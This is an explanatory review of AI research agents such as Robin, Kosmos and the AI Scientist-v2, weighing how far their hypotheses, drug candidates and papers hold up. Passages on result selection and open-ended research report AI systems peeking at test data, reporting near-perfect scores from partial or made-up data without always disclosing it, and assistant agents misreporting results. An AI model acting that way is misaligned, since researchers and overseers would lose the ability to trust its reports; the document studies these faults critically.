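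The researchers validated the reviewer on conference submissions, which normally describe experiments that were actually run. Machine-written papers more often describe experiments that weren't, as two of the three submissions did. A direct test would be to introduce known faults into the experiments of papers with correct code, have the system write them up again, and see whether the reviewer's scores fall.

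## Robin, May 2025: hypotheses revised after experiments that people carried out

Robin works on diseases, so people have to do its experiments, whereas the AI Scientist-v2 could run its own because they were computer programs. FutureHouse built Robin to propose drugs and a way to test them, analyse the data that people upload, and then propose again. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, preprint, May 2025) presented the system with one full case, a search for drugs against dry age-related macular degeneration (dry AMD). The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026, the same day as Google's paper on the co-scientist.

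Dry AMD is the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries and has few treatments. In the less common wet form, abnormal blood vessels also grow in the retina. The study focused on the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a layer of cells behind the eye's light-sensing cells. RPE cells engulf and digest the worn-out tips that the light-sensing cells shed, a process called phagocytosis.

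### From the name of a disease to an assay

Robin started with only the name of the disease, dry AMD. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote general questions about it, and an agent called Crow searched the literature and answered them in short summaries. After reviewing 151 papers, Robin proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease. Crow then wrote a report on each one, describing a cell model and an assay for testing drugs in it.

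Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the ten reports in all 45 possible pairs, with instructions to favour assays that were biologically relevant, quick and simple to perform in an ordinary laboratory. The winning proposal was to look for drugs that increase phagocytosis by RPE cells.

Robin made this first choice by generate-and-rank search, and every later step depended on it. Ghareeb and colleagues cite evidence that RPE phagocytosis declines with age, and declines more in people with AMD. But this evidence does not show that increasing phagocytosis would preserve sight, and the laboratory tested none of the other nine mechanisms.

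### Thirty candidates and the first drugs tested

Robin reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs. Falcon, an agent that does longer literature searches than Crow, wrote a detailed evaluation of each. The judge then compared 300 of the 435 possible pairs, chosen at random, so each drug was compared about 20 times. A statistical model related to Elo turned the results into a ranking.

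Experts compared pairs of Robin's drug proposals, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used their choices to write this judge's instructions. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten, compared with about 3.3 for ten drugs picked at random from 30. Ghareeb and colleagues don't mention using fresh comparisons for this check, so the match may be partly due to testing the judge on the same choices used to write its instructions. The check also measures how well the judge imitates experts, who were themselves inconsistent. When they saw the same pair again, they made the same choice only 61 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the judge and 50 percent expected by chance.

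According to the preprint, the researchers tested the top five candidates: exendin-4, fingolimod, MFGE8, Y-27632, and a combination of AICAR and TUDCA. Robin's published instructions call for single drugs only, and the preprint does not explain where the combination came from. A figure caption also labels MFGE8 as the positive control, a treatment that researchers already expect to work.

However, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) write in FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, that the team tested ten drugs in the first round. The preprint's list of drugs fits that number better, since it contains 21 compounds, or 20 treatments if AICAR and TUDCA count as one, and the second round had ten. The difference matters because one hit in five tests is a more impressive first success than one in ten.

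The researchers also changed the assay. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fluorescent fragments of light-sensing cells, the material RPE cells digest in the eye. The researchers used pHrodo beads instead because they were available. These beads glow in the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it has engulfed, but a drug could increase the uptake of beads without having the same effect on the natural material.

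The cells came from ARPE-19, a standard human cell line. Researchers treated them with a drug for one hour, added the beads and measured the glow three hours later. They used a single dose of each drug, choosing the highest when the literature suggested several. The doses varied enormously, with 1 micromolar (μM) listed for fingolimod and 10 millimolar, ten thousand times as much, for siponimod, which acts on some of the same receptors. The siponimod figure may be a misprint, but if it isn't, a failure at that dose would be almost meaningless.

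The team followed up on the drug Y-27632. It blocks Rho kinase (ROCK), an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton. The preprint charts the increase in phagocytosis, but its text gives no fold change for this round.

### Ten analyses of the same data

Finch, the data-analysis agent, writes and runs code in a notebook until it submits an answer. The flow cytometer, which measured the glow, records thousands of particles from each well, and an analyst has to decide which are single living cells. Researchers make this decision differently, and Finch's choices also vary between runs. Robin can therefore start ten independent Finch runs on the same data and combine their findings into a consensus.

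A consensus reduces the effect of one odd analysis, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the runs share. It also adds no biological evidence, because ten analyses of one experiment all use the same data.

Finch chose its methods with some guidance. Its instructions for the drug tests specified which control well to use for drawing the boundaries and recommended Dunnett's test, which compares several treatments with one control and adjusts for the number of comparisons. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that Finch relies heavily on instructions from experts. A human analysis of the same data confirmed the first-round results.

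### The RNA experiment and ABCA1

After the first analysis, Robin proposed follow-up experiments, one of which was to sequence the RNA of cells treated with Y-27632. RNA levels show how active each gene is, so the experiment could help explain how the drug affects phagocytosis. People treated new cells, sequenced the RNA and matched the sequences to the human genome. Finch then compared gene activity in treated and untreated cells. Both groups had received beads.

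The gene ABCA1 was three times as active in the treated cells. It encodes a pump that moves cholesterol and other lipids out of cells, and a related gene, ABCA4, has a known role in macular degeneration. Across eight Finch runs, most analyses found the same genes to be significantly changed, and a human analysis gave similar results.

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the increase in ABCA1 (adjusted p ≈ 10⁻⁸³), but what the increase means is much less certain. Y-27632 might switch on the gene directly, or the gene might become more active because the cells have engulfed more beads. Treating cells with Y-27632 without adding beads would help distinguish these possibilities, and removing ABCA1 would show whether the drug's effect on phagocytosis depends on it. Ghareeb and colleagues say further work is needed to find out whether the changes in gene activity are specific to this drug.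 For now, the "possible novel target" in the abstract is a hypothesis based on RNA levels.

### The second round and ripasudil

Rodriques and colleagues say that Robin's new drug proposals used data from the first round of drug tests, which matches the preprint. The RNA experiment and the second round were therefore separate responses to the same result. Some accounts instead describe the RNA experiment as a step toward ripasudil. For example, Tran writes in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* (*The Scientist*) that Robin built on the ABCA1 finding when it suggested new drugs.

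Robin condensed Finch's analysis into written insights and used these when it generated the second round of candidates. The preprint includes the instructions for generating the first list, which have a place for background literature, but not the wording that added the laboratory results. It also doesn't give the length of the second list or explain how people chose ten drugs from it.

One of the ten was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor. *The Application of Rho Kinase Inhibitors in the Management of Glaucoma* reports that Japan approved ripasudil in 2014 for glaucoma and high pressure in the eye, and that a year of monitoring after approval found no new safety concerns. Its existing use in the eye makes it an attractive candidate, but a glaucoma drug can work at the front of the eye, and dry AMD damages the back.

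Finch's analysis found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold over the control, while the human analysis of the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. Ghareeb and colleagues report both figures without explaining the gap. The only difference in method they describe is that the human analyst subtracted a small background signal. Subtracting the same background from both groups makes the ratio larger, so this step can't explain the lower human figure. Clinical Laboratory International, a trade publication, wrote that human analysts confirmed Finch's conclusions, but they confirmed only the direction of the effect. The two estimates of its size differ by a factor of more than four.

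Ghareeb and colleagues also say that ripasudil outperformed Y-27632, though the ripasudil dose was five times higher (100 μM against 20 μM). They take the result as a sign that Robin can improve its hypotheses through feedback, but they say a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer treatment.

| Step | Number of candidates | What Robin did | What people did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
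| Mechanism and assay | 10 | Proposed and ranked them | Replaced the natural material with beads | RPE phagocytosis chosen |
| First drugs | 30 proposed, 5 or 10 tested | Proposed and ranked them, analysed the data | Set the doses, ran the tests, wrote Finch's instructions | Y-27632 increased phagocytosis |
| RNA sequencing | 1 follow-up reported | Proposed it, compared gene activity | Ran it, matched sequences to the genome | ABCA1 up 3-fold |
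| Second drugs | 10 tested | Proposed them, analysed the data | Ran the tests, repeated the analysis | Ripasudil up 7.5-fold (Finch) or 1.75-fold (human) |

### Would a larger first round have found it too?

The team did not compare the second round with a larger first one. Such a comparison looks feasible, since Finch's instructions mention three 96-well plates, and all 30 original candidates would fit on one plate with three wells per drug. The main extra cost would probably have been buying the compounds.

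Without that comparison, finding the best drug in the second round is only weak evidence that feedback helped. If Robin had learned nothing and both rounds drew drugs of the same average quality, the best drug would still often come from the second round. This would happen two-thirds of the time if people tested five drugs and then ten, and half the time if they tested ten in each round. Even if feedback guaranteed that the best drug came from the second round, that result would be only 1.5 to 2 times as likely as it would be with no learning.

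The kind of drug Robin chose is better evidence that it revised its hypotheses than the drug's score is. After the ROCK inhibitor Y-27632 worked, Robin suggested ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor already used as an eye medicine, and its written proposal drew on the first results. A sensible pharmacologist might have done the same. But these are the only two ROCK inhibitors on the preprint's list of drugs, so at least nine of the ten second-round choices were not direct follow-ups of the successful class. A few may have been indirectly connected, since simvastatin, for example, can reduce the activity of the same pathway. Most of the second round still looks like another broad search.

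Robin also proposed ripasudil without any laboratory results when the team had it suggest drugs for ten other diseases. Its top three for glaucoma were netarsudil, Y-27632 and ripasudil, all ROCK inhibitors, but glaucoma is an easy case because ripasudil is an established treatment for it. For Charcot-Marie-Tooth disease, a nerve disorder, the top ten again included several ROCK inhibitors. A longer first list for dry AMD might well have contained ripasudil, though the published results don't show whether it would have ranked high enough for anyone to test it.

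### What changed in the *Nature* version

The most important addition is a test in primary human RPE cells, which come directly from human tissue and usually resemble cells in the body more closely than a long-established line such as ARPE-19. The test also remeasures drugs that the team had selected for doing well in an earlier test, which is the right way to correct an exaggerated winning score. Neither the updated FutureHouse post nor *Robin*, Ghareeb's (2026) announcement for Edison Scientific, the spinout that built Kosmos, gives an effect size in these cells, so it is hard to tell from them whether ripasudil's advantage shrank.

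The other addition is KL001, an experimental compound that acts on cryptochrome, a protein in the cell's daily clock. Robin's hypothesis was that changing the clock's rhythm would increase phagocytosis. This is plausible because RPE cells normally do much of their phagocytosis at a particular time of day. Ghareeb writes that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had proposed this mechanism before. Nobody has given KL001 to people, so it lacks the safety record that makes ripasudil attractive.

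The 2026 paper presents KL001 as a main finding, but the 2025 preprint had already listed it among the drugs, at a dose of 50 μM, without discussing it. The preprint describes ripasudil as the most potent of the compounds tested. The change may simply reflect further experiments, but people also decided which of about 20 treatments to emphasize.

The *Nature* abstract describes the results more carefully in places than the preprint's abstract did. The preprint claimed "a novel treatment" for dry AMD, but then called ripasudil a "promising therapeutic candidate". The *Nature* abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026), refers to therapeutic candidates and says that Robin confirmed "in vitro efficacy" for ripasudil and KL001, meaning an effect in cells outside the body. It also replaces the preprint's "experimental plans" with "experimental directions", which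 is more accurate because Robin produced outlines and people worked out the protocols. It still calls Robin the first AI system to "autonomously discover and validate" such candidates, although people did the physical part of the validation.

Some summaries omit this caution. *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, says that Robin confirmed the drug's efficacy in laboratory experiments. The published tests measured how much material cells engulfed, but a reader could easily take the claim to mean efficacy against the disease.

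### Was the hypothesis new?

The dispute over novelty began with the preprint, when critics pointed to earlier work on ROCK inhibitors in eye disease, including a 2017 review of ROCK as a drug target in retinal diseases. In Tran's article, Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said he thought the authors would readily admit that anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful. He also doubted the claim of full automation but found the tools interesting.

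FutureHouse replied that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed ROCK inhibitors for dry AMD, and that the idea would have been very hard to reach without its agents. Ali Ghareeb, an ophthalmologist, stressed that dry and wet AMD have different genetic risk factors and diverge as they progress. Proposing a drug for the wet form therefore does not automatically mean proposing it for the dry form. But he also said that the two share early changes in RPE cells, which makes it more obvious to try a drug class from one in the other.

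The preprint contains the strongest evidence that Robin's idea of using Y-27632 to strengthen phagocytosis was a short step from published work. When the team looked for the source of the idea, they found a single paper in Robin's literature search, a 2023 article by Si, Zheng and Zhao on the role of RPE cells in AMD. It reported that Y-27632 improves phagocytosis in human RPE cells that do it poorly. The preprint also cites a 2021 study by Mao and Finnemann, which found that blocking ROCK restores phagocytosis in RPE cells lacking a receptor they normally need for it. Silvia Finnemann later joined the project and is a co-author of the *Nature* version, *A Multi-agent System for Automating Scientific Discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2026).

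The claim that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry AMD may still be correct. It concerns one drug and one form of a disease, and it fits Robin's purpose of finding useful connections that researchers have published but not acted on. It is weak evidence that Robin can make discoveries that experts would not. The team partly accepted this point and told Tran that the result was not a "move 37" moment, a reference to the AlphaGo move that astonished professional Go players in 2016.

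Andrew White, FutureHouse's co-founder, responded to the criticism that the idea was obvious by saying that "it will be helpful for patients at the end of the pipeline". If the drug works, patients won't care who could have thought of it, but nobody knows yet whether it works. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the two *Nature* papers, notes that the authors call for preclinical tests and clinical trials. The cell experiments lasted a few hours, while dry AMD develops over years.

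### How much planning two rounds can show

Robin goes further than the co-scientist because it is designed to use laboratory results, though this step is optional. According to the software's instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Robin*, users with experimental data can have it analysed and used to produce a new list of candidates. Without such data, Robin only generates and ranks candidates, as it did for the ten other diseases.

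In the dry AMD study, the results appear to have influenced what came next. This is adaptive experimental planning, but the results mainly determined which drug went into a standard next step. If fingolimod had been the drug to follow up, Robin would presumably have suggested sequencing cells treated with it and looked for similar drugs. Ghareeb and colleagues noticed that Robin almost always used its tools in the same order, so they replaced the agent that had directed the work with a fixed sequence of steps in a notebook. The released version therefore has little ability to choose a different kind of step, such as abandoning phagocytosis and returning to one of the other nine mechanisms.

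There is no sign that Robin chose experiments with later ones in mind. It chose an assay before it chose drugs, but its designers had fixed that order. The RNA experiment could have led to a better second round, but the published account does not connect the two. Robin also has no fixed number of rounds to plan for, because the cycle continues until a person is satisfied with a candidate. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes a system that uses Bayesian experiment design, and contrasts that system with literature-grounded ones such as Robin. Nothing in Robin's published instructions requires it to estimate how informative an experiment would be.

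People decided how many drugs to test, which follow-up to run and when to stop. Rodriques and colleagues write that the intellectual framework was "entirely AI-driven", but this leaves out the human choice of beads and doses and the expert instructions given to both the judge and Finch. Robin can fairly be credited with proposing the mechanism and the drugs.

With two rounds of drug tests, earlier results could change the choice of drugs only once. That can save a lot of work, as the drug threshold example showed, but one choice in one disease can't show how often the system chooses well. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, calls the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal", and Robin's second round fits that description.

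Researchers could answer part of the question without laboratory work by running Robin's second round many times with the real results, with no results, and with false results in which Y-27632 failed and fingolimod succeeded. If Robin proposed ripasudil about equally often in all three conditions, the first experiment had little to do with the drug's discovery. If Robin proposed it mainly with the real results, it was using them, and researchers could then test in the laboratory whether the drugs it chose that way work better than the next ten on the original list.

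## Do machine-generated ideas and papers hold up when carried out?

Laboratories have tested only a few of the co-scientist's and Robin's hypotheses, and rarely alongside ideas from people. Carrying out a computer science idea takes weeks of programming but no wet lab, so outside researchers have tested more machine-generated ideas in that field under controlled conditions.

### Four thousand ideas, about two hundred of them distinct

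*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from 49 researchers with ideas from a language-model agent. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics such as safety and factuality. Each human idea had a machine counterpart on the same topic. A model rewrote every proposal in one style to hide its origin, and 79 researchers then scored the proposals blind.

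The agent used a simple generate-and-rank search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the abstracts of related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic. The program removed near-duplicates, expanded the rest into full proposals and ranked them in a five-round tournament of pairwise comparisons. Reviewers saw the top-ranked proposals and a separate set that Si had picked by hand from the same output.

Reviewers rated the agent's ideas as more novel than the human ideas, with an average score of 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84. Si's hand-picked set scored 5.81. The agent's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but that difference could easily be due to chance. The agent's ideas were the ones it ranked highest from a large pool, while the researchers had not offered their best work. Most of the researchers (37 of 49) thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed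 it in about the top 43 percent of their own past ideas.

Most of the ideas were also near-duplicates. The team discarded any idea whose similarity in meaning to an earlier one exceeded a threshold. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas per topic survived, and the share of new ideas kept falling as the agent wrote more. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, later ran the same program on other topics with 500 ideas each and kept about 138 per topic. The larger runs therefore produced eight times as many ideas but only about 45 percent more distinct ones.

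In generate-and-rank search, N should count only distinct candidates. In the normal model with a perfect judge, the best of 4,000 independent ideas would be about 3.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of 200 about 2.7. Going from 138 distinct ideas to 200 adds only 0.13 standard deviations. These figures are approximate because the team set the similarity threshold by inspection and two similarly worded ideas can differ in a detail that matters.

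The agent's judge was weak too. Given pairs of conference submissions rewritten as proposals, it picked the accepted one 71 percent of the time. Those submissions described methods that their authors had already tried, which may have made them easier to tell apart. On the study's own ideas, it was right 53.3 percent of the time when separating the best-reviewed quarter from the worst-reviewed quarter. The reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1 percent of the time. Judging from the reported percentages, the judge's test set probably had about 60 ideas. Random guessing on a set that size would usually score between 37 and 63 percent, so the judge's 53.3 percent is not good evidence that it did better than chance.

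### Scores before and after the work was done

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the earlier study, 19 written by people and 24 by the agent. Each researcher chose a topic and was randomly assigned an idea. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details such as datasets, but not the proposed method. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

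| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Agent's ideas, before | Agent's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The agent's ideas lost between one and two points on every measure, significantly more than the human ideas did. The human ideas had higher final scores on all four measures, but when each idea is counted once, these differences could be due to chance. So the agent's lead disappeared, but the study doesn't establish that its ideas were worse.

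Before the work was done, reviewers had to guess whether a method would succeed, and some scored it on the assumption that it would. Afterwards they could see that it barely beat a simple alternative or took too many resources to run. Some of the agent's proposals were also impractical. One called for a dataset that does not exist, and six called for human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. Leaving out those six projects did not change the result. Careless work on the agent's ideas probably doesn't explain the result, since reviewers gave both groups of projects the same average score for code quality and found them about equally faithful to the original proposals.

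The study also measured the correlation between the first and second scores, which corresponds closely to r in the normal model. Among the agent's 24 ideas, it was −0.09 for the overall score, 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.32 for excitement. Because the sample is so small, the 95 percent interval for the overall score is wide, from about −0.48 to 0.32. Even at the top of that interval, the best-scoring of 200 ideas would be only about 0.9 standard deviations above average, instead of 2.7.

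These correlations may understate how useful the first scores were. The scores after execution are also noisy, and reviewers saw only proposals that had already ranked near the top of the agent's pool. Reviewers may be able to reject terrible ideas even if they can't rank the good ones.

The experts' first scores predicted the results of human ideas poorly too, and the overall correlation was 0.16. Making a language model agree more with experts therefore might not help it predict results much better. This matters for Robin, whose judge had instructions derived from experts' choices, though pharmacologists may predict drug tests better than computer scientists predict prompting experiments.

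The optimizer's curse alone can't explain the drop, because nobody chose the ideas by the reviewers' scores. Another possible explanation is that the ranker and the reviewers both favor proposals that sound new and ambitious. In the 2024 study, reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and only 0.10 with feasibility. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) cites another study, HindSight, in which ideas that a language model rated as more novel were less likely to match later research. This is weaker evidence, because a truly original idea might also have no match.

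### New ideas, or old ones in new words

Some of the ideas only seemed new. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to assume that machine-written research was copied and to look for the source. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 newly generated proposals from the Stanford program, four that the Stanford team had published as examples, and ten papers by Sakana's first AI Scientist. They scored each document's overlap with earlier work from 1 to 5. A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier works without credit, and a 5 meant that the method matched existing work step for step.

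Twelve documents (24 percent) received a 4 or 5 that the source papers' authors confirmed. Six more received such scores, but Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors. The confirmed cases include two of the four Stanford examples and three of the ten Sakana papers. One Stanford example proposed measuring a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". The reviewers in the 2024 study had not noticed that this was the "weighted adjacency matrix" of a 2023 paper under another name.

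The program's plagiarism check removed only about 1 percent of proposals. To test this kind of check, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 known papers. The check caught 51 percent of them when it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69 percent when it ran on GPT-4o. Both models caught about 89 percent when given the source paper, so the main difficulty is finding the right paper among millions. Beel and colleagues had encountered the same problem in their audit.

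Experts who presume copying may overestimate it, and in four cases the source authors lowered the score by two points or more. A bigger limitation is that nobody searched human-written proposals the same way. Many of those also resemble earlier work, so the 24 percent figure doesn't show how much worse machine-generated proposals are.

Copies reduce the effective N further, since an idea can be unique within the pool and still duplicate something in the literature. A judge who rewards apparent novelty may even favour a familiar method described in unfamiliar terms. A copied method may still work well, because someone has already shown that it does, so copying weakens a claim of discovery more than it reduces the idea's usefulness.

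### Choosing which results to report

A system that runs its own experiments depends less on judging plans, but it still has to choose among results. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined how The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, another open-source system that writes whole papers, make this choice. They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the models could not have memorised the answers.

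Machine-learning researchers fit a model on training data, compare versions on validation data, and keep the test data for one final measurement. Luo and colleagues took sets of five completed experiments that ranked the same on all three datasets. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment on training and validation data had the worst test score. A system that ignored the test data would have kept choosing the same experiment.

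| Chosen experiment's rank on training and validation data | AI Scientist-v2, original scores | AI Scientist-v2, test scores reversed | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 82% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Second to fourth | 18% | 19.5% | 20.5% | 46.5% |
| Worst | 0% | 49% | 1% | 10% |

After the reversal, the AI Scientist-v2 chose the worst experiment about half the time. Its tree search builds on the experiments it selects, so the test data can influence the whole course of a study. The system still adapts to results, but it no longer has an independent measurement of its final method.

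This inflates the reported score more when the test set is small. Suppose five programs are all truly 80 percent accurate and their errors are independent. On average, the highest of their five scores will exceed 80 percent by about half a percentage point with 10,000 test questions, and by 3.3 points with 200, the number in Sakana's accepted workshop paper. Luo and colleagues did not measure the inflation in finished papers.

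They also asked each system to choose four of 20 datasets, which were divided into five groups by difficulty. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list 82 percent of the time. The AI Scientist-v2 made 47 percent of its choices from the easiest group when it could see the best known score for each dataset, and 18 percent when it could not. An even spread across the groups would be 20 percent.

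To look for cheating, the researchers gave 20 or 30 percent of the test examples wrong labels, so that a sound method should score no more than about 80 or 70 percent. Neither system trained on the test data. But in four of 20 runs, the AI Scientist-v2 reported scores between 97 and 100 percent. It had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and the papers did not always mention this. The researchers found no deliberate misuse of metrics, although the order in which they listed two equally valid metrics affected which ones Agent Laboratory reported.

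Readers of the papers would have missed most of this. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for such faults in a set of cases, half of which contained one. Some of the faults were planted. The model was right 51 percent of the time when given only the paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74 percent of the time when given the code and the logs of the whole run. Conferences that accept machine-written papers could reasonably require both the code and the logs. The tests cover two systems on one artificial task with models from 2025, so the exact rates may differ for other systems.

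### Newer models run the experiments but still choose them poorly

In *IdeaTaste* (2026), blind reviewers scored proposals by newer models 20 points below papers from 2026 on expected success, but only 4 points below on presentation. The comparison favors the papers, since their methods had presumably already been made to work. The blinding was also imperfect, as reviewers flagged 86 percent of the proposals as AI-generated, against 39 percent of the papers. How a model was given its task greatly affected the variety of its ideas but hardly affected how closely they followed human research. Better instructions may therefore reduce duplication without bringing the ideas closer to those researchers pursue.

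Newer models have been much more successful at carrying ideas out. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a program that turns ideas into code and runs the code. When Claude 4.5 Opus and Sonnet proposed ways to train a small language model faster, more than 90 percent of their ideas ran successfully, a much higher share than with Sakana's first system.

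The team also compared generating ideas with and without feedback from results, a comparison missing from the tests of the AI Scientist-v2's tree search. GPT-5 wrote up to 240 ideas for the training task, either without seeing any results or in batches of 80, with each new batch drawing on the results of earlier ones. The two methods started at about the same level, but the one with feedback was clearly ahead from the second batch on. This is good evidence that seeing results improves later ideas more than extra attempts alone would, but it covers only one model on one task with an automatic score.

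With feedback, the best training recipe took 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the starting code and 2.1 for the best human entry in a public competition. On a second task, teaching a small model mathematics, the search raised accuracy from 48.0 to 69.4 percent. The best student in a Stanford course had reached 68.8 percent. The 69.4 percent is probably a little too high because it is the top score among several hundred ideas tested on the same validation questions. Only Claude 4.5 Opus improved steadily throughout the search. When the team instead retrained a model on the results, its average idea improved but its best did not. The model settled on a few simple ideas, so lack of variety remained a problem even with real results.

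In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions that have no automatic score. The questions came from two unpublished papers, one on controlling the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when tables of data differ from those a model learned from. For each paper's central question, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model fees and additional computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results on a six-point scale, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

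The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing their own computing environment. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. In the final papers, Kirgis and colleagues found no invented results like those in the work of Sakana's first system. Assistant agents had misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was instructed to check their work, caught every case.

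The agents still chose experiments poorly. They tested promising hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when they failed these weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no solution of that kind existed. Both adjusted individual experiments in response to results, but neither started over.

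The agents could also consult a separate reviewer agent, but the extra criticism did not help. In about 15 rounds, the reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human authors, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviewer may not have been a good judge either, since it was never given a strong paper.

A second attempt at the question about tables, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, failed in similar ways, although this agent did find a realistic dataset. It spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days, whereas the Claude agents had left more than half of theirs unspent, so neither model managed its budget well.

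Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew a machine had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own approach to each question. The agents had to submit a paper and could not just report failure, which may have pushed one of them toward its negative conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are publicly sceptical of imminent runaway self-improvement in AI. They plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

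## Kosmos, November 2025: a shared record that steers some 200 agent runs

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could run hundreds of experiments but often chose the next one badly. To guide that choice, Kosmos, which Edison Scientific released on 5 November 2025, consults a shared record of findings, called the world model, before each new round of tasks. Rodriques and Hinks (2025) explain in the launch announcement, *Kosmos*, that a single agent can take only a limited number of steps because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Kosmos therefore spreads the work over about 200 shorter runs and keeps their findings in the world model.

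### One run, from objective to reports

A scientist supplies a research objective, a dataset and a description of the data. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, the technical report of the same name, then describe a repeating cycle:

1. Kosmos launches up to ten tasks in parallel. Each goes to a data-analysis agent, which writes and runs code in a notebook, or to a literature agent, which searches for papers and reads them.
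2. When the tasks are finished, Kosmos adds summaries of their outputs to the world model.
3. It queries the world model to propose the tasks for the next cycle.

The scientist can't intervene during these cycles, which run for up to 12 hours and end when the system judges that it has met the objective. It then writes three or four reports, in which every statement links to a notebook or a published paper.

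An average run has 166 data-analysis rollouts, which execute 42,000 lines of code, and 36 literature rollouts, which read 1,500 papers. That comes to about 250 lines of code per analysis and 42 papers per literature search. On Edison Scientific's home page, Tonio Buonassisi, a professor of mechanical engineering and co-author of the technical report, describes a larger run with roughly 292 analyses in 24 hours.

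A typical run has 202 rollouts over 20 cycles, or about ten per cycle. Tasks in the same cycle can't use each other's results, so the longest possible chain of dependent tasks is about 20 rather than 200. Twenty cycles still provide plenty of feedback. In the drug threshold example, ten tests per round would find the right one of 1,024 positions in three rounds. Each analysis agent can also adjust its own code as it sees the output.

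The reports don't cite most of the rollouts. Each report makes about 25 claims based on eight or nine rollouts, so three or four reports cite at most 36 of the 202. The others may have ruled out explanations, suggested later tasks, or produced nothing useful.

### A chain of analyses on cooled mouse brains

The best-documented example uses data from a study by Kamal and colleagues, which was unpublished when Kosmos ran. They activated nerve cells that regulate body temperature in mice. Some mice were allowed to cool and entered a torpor-like state, while others were kept in a warm chamber. Only the mice that cooled were protected from brain injury. The dataset listed the amounts of many small molecules in the brains of six cooled mice, five warm ones and six controls. The objective was to identify metabolic changes that might explain the protection.

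Kosmos's explanation concerned nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Cells can make nucleotides from scratch or recycle them from used parts, which takes less energy. Mitchener and colleagues present the analyses in this order:

| Task | Result | What it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Compare all the molecules in cooled and warm mice, and find which pathways they belong to | Nucleotide metabolism changed most | Look at nucleotides in detail |
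| Compare nucleotides with the parts that cells recycle into them | The parts became scarcer and the nucleotides more abundant | Cooled brains may recycle more |
| Search the literature on recycling | Recycling saves energy when oxygen or temperature is low | The explanation is plausible |
| Check whether nucleotide levels follow the raw materials for making them from scratch | No strong relationship | Recycling is the likelier source |

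Any analyst could have planned the first task before seeing the data. The second and fourth depended on the first task's results. The scientists had also supplied a file of fat measurements, and if fats had changed most, there would have been little reason to compare nucleotides with their recycled parts. The fourth task is the most interesting because it tests a rival explanation and goes beyond what Kamal and colleagues had done.

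The origin of each task is less certain. Mitchener and colleagues number the three analyses r2, r11 and r15 but don't report which cycles they belonged to. If r11 and r15 ran side by side, the fourth task was a response to the first result and not to the second. People also picked out this chain afterwards, and a few of 200 unconnected analyses of one dataset would probably form a sensible story too.

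Mitchener and colleagues also mention preliminary runs, for this case and two others, in which preparing the data differently led Kosmos to different topics and results. They don't show those runs or say how many there were.

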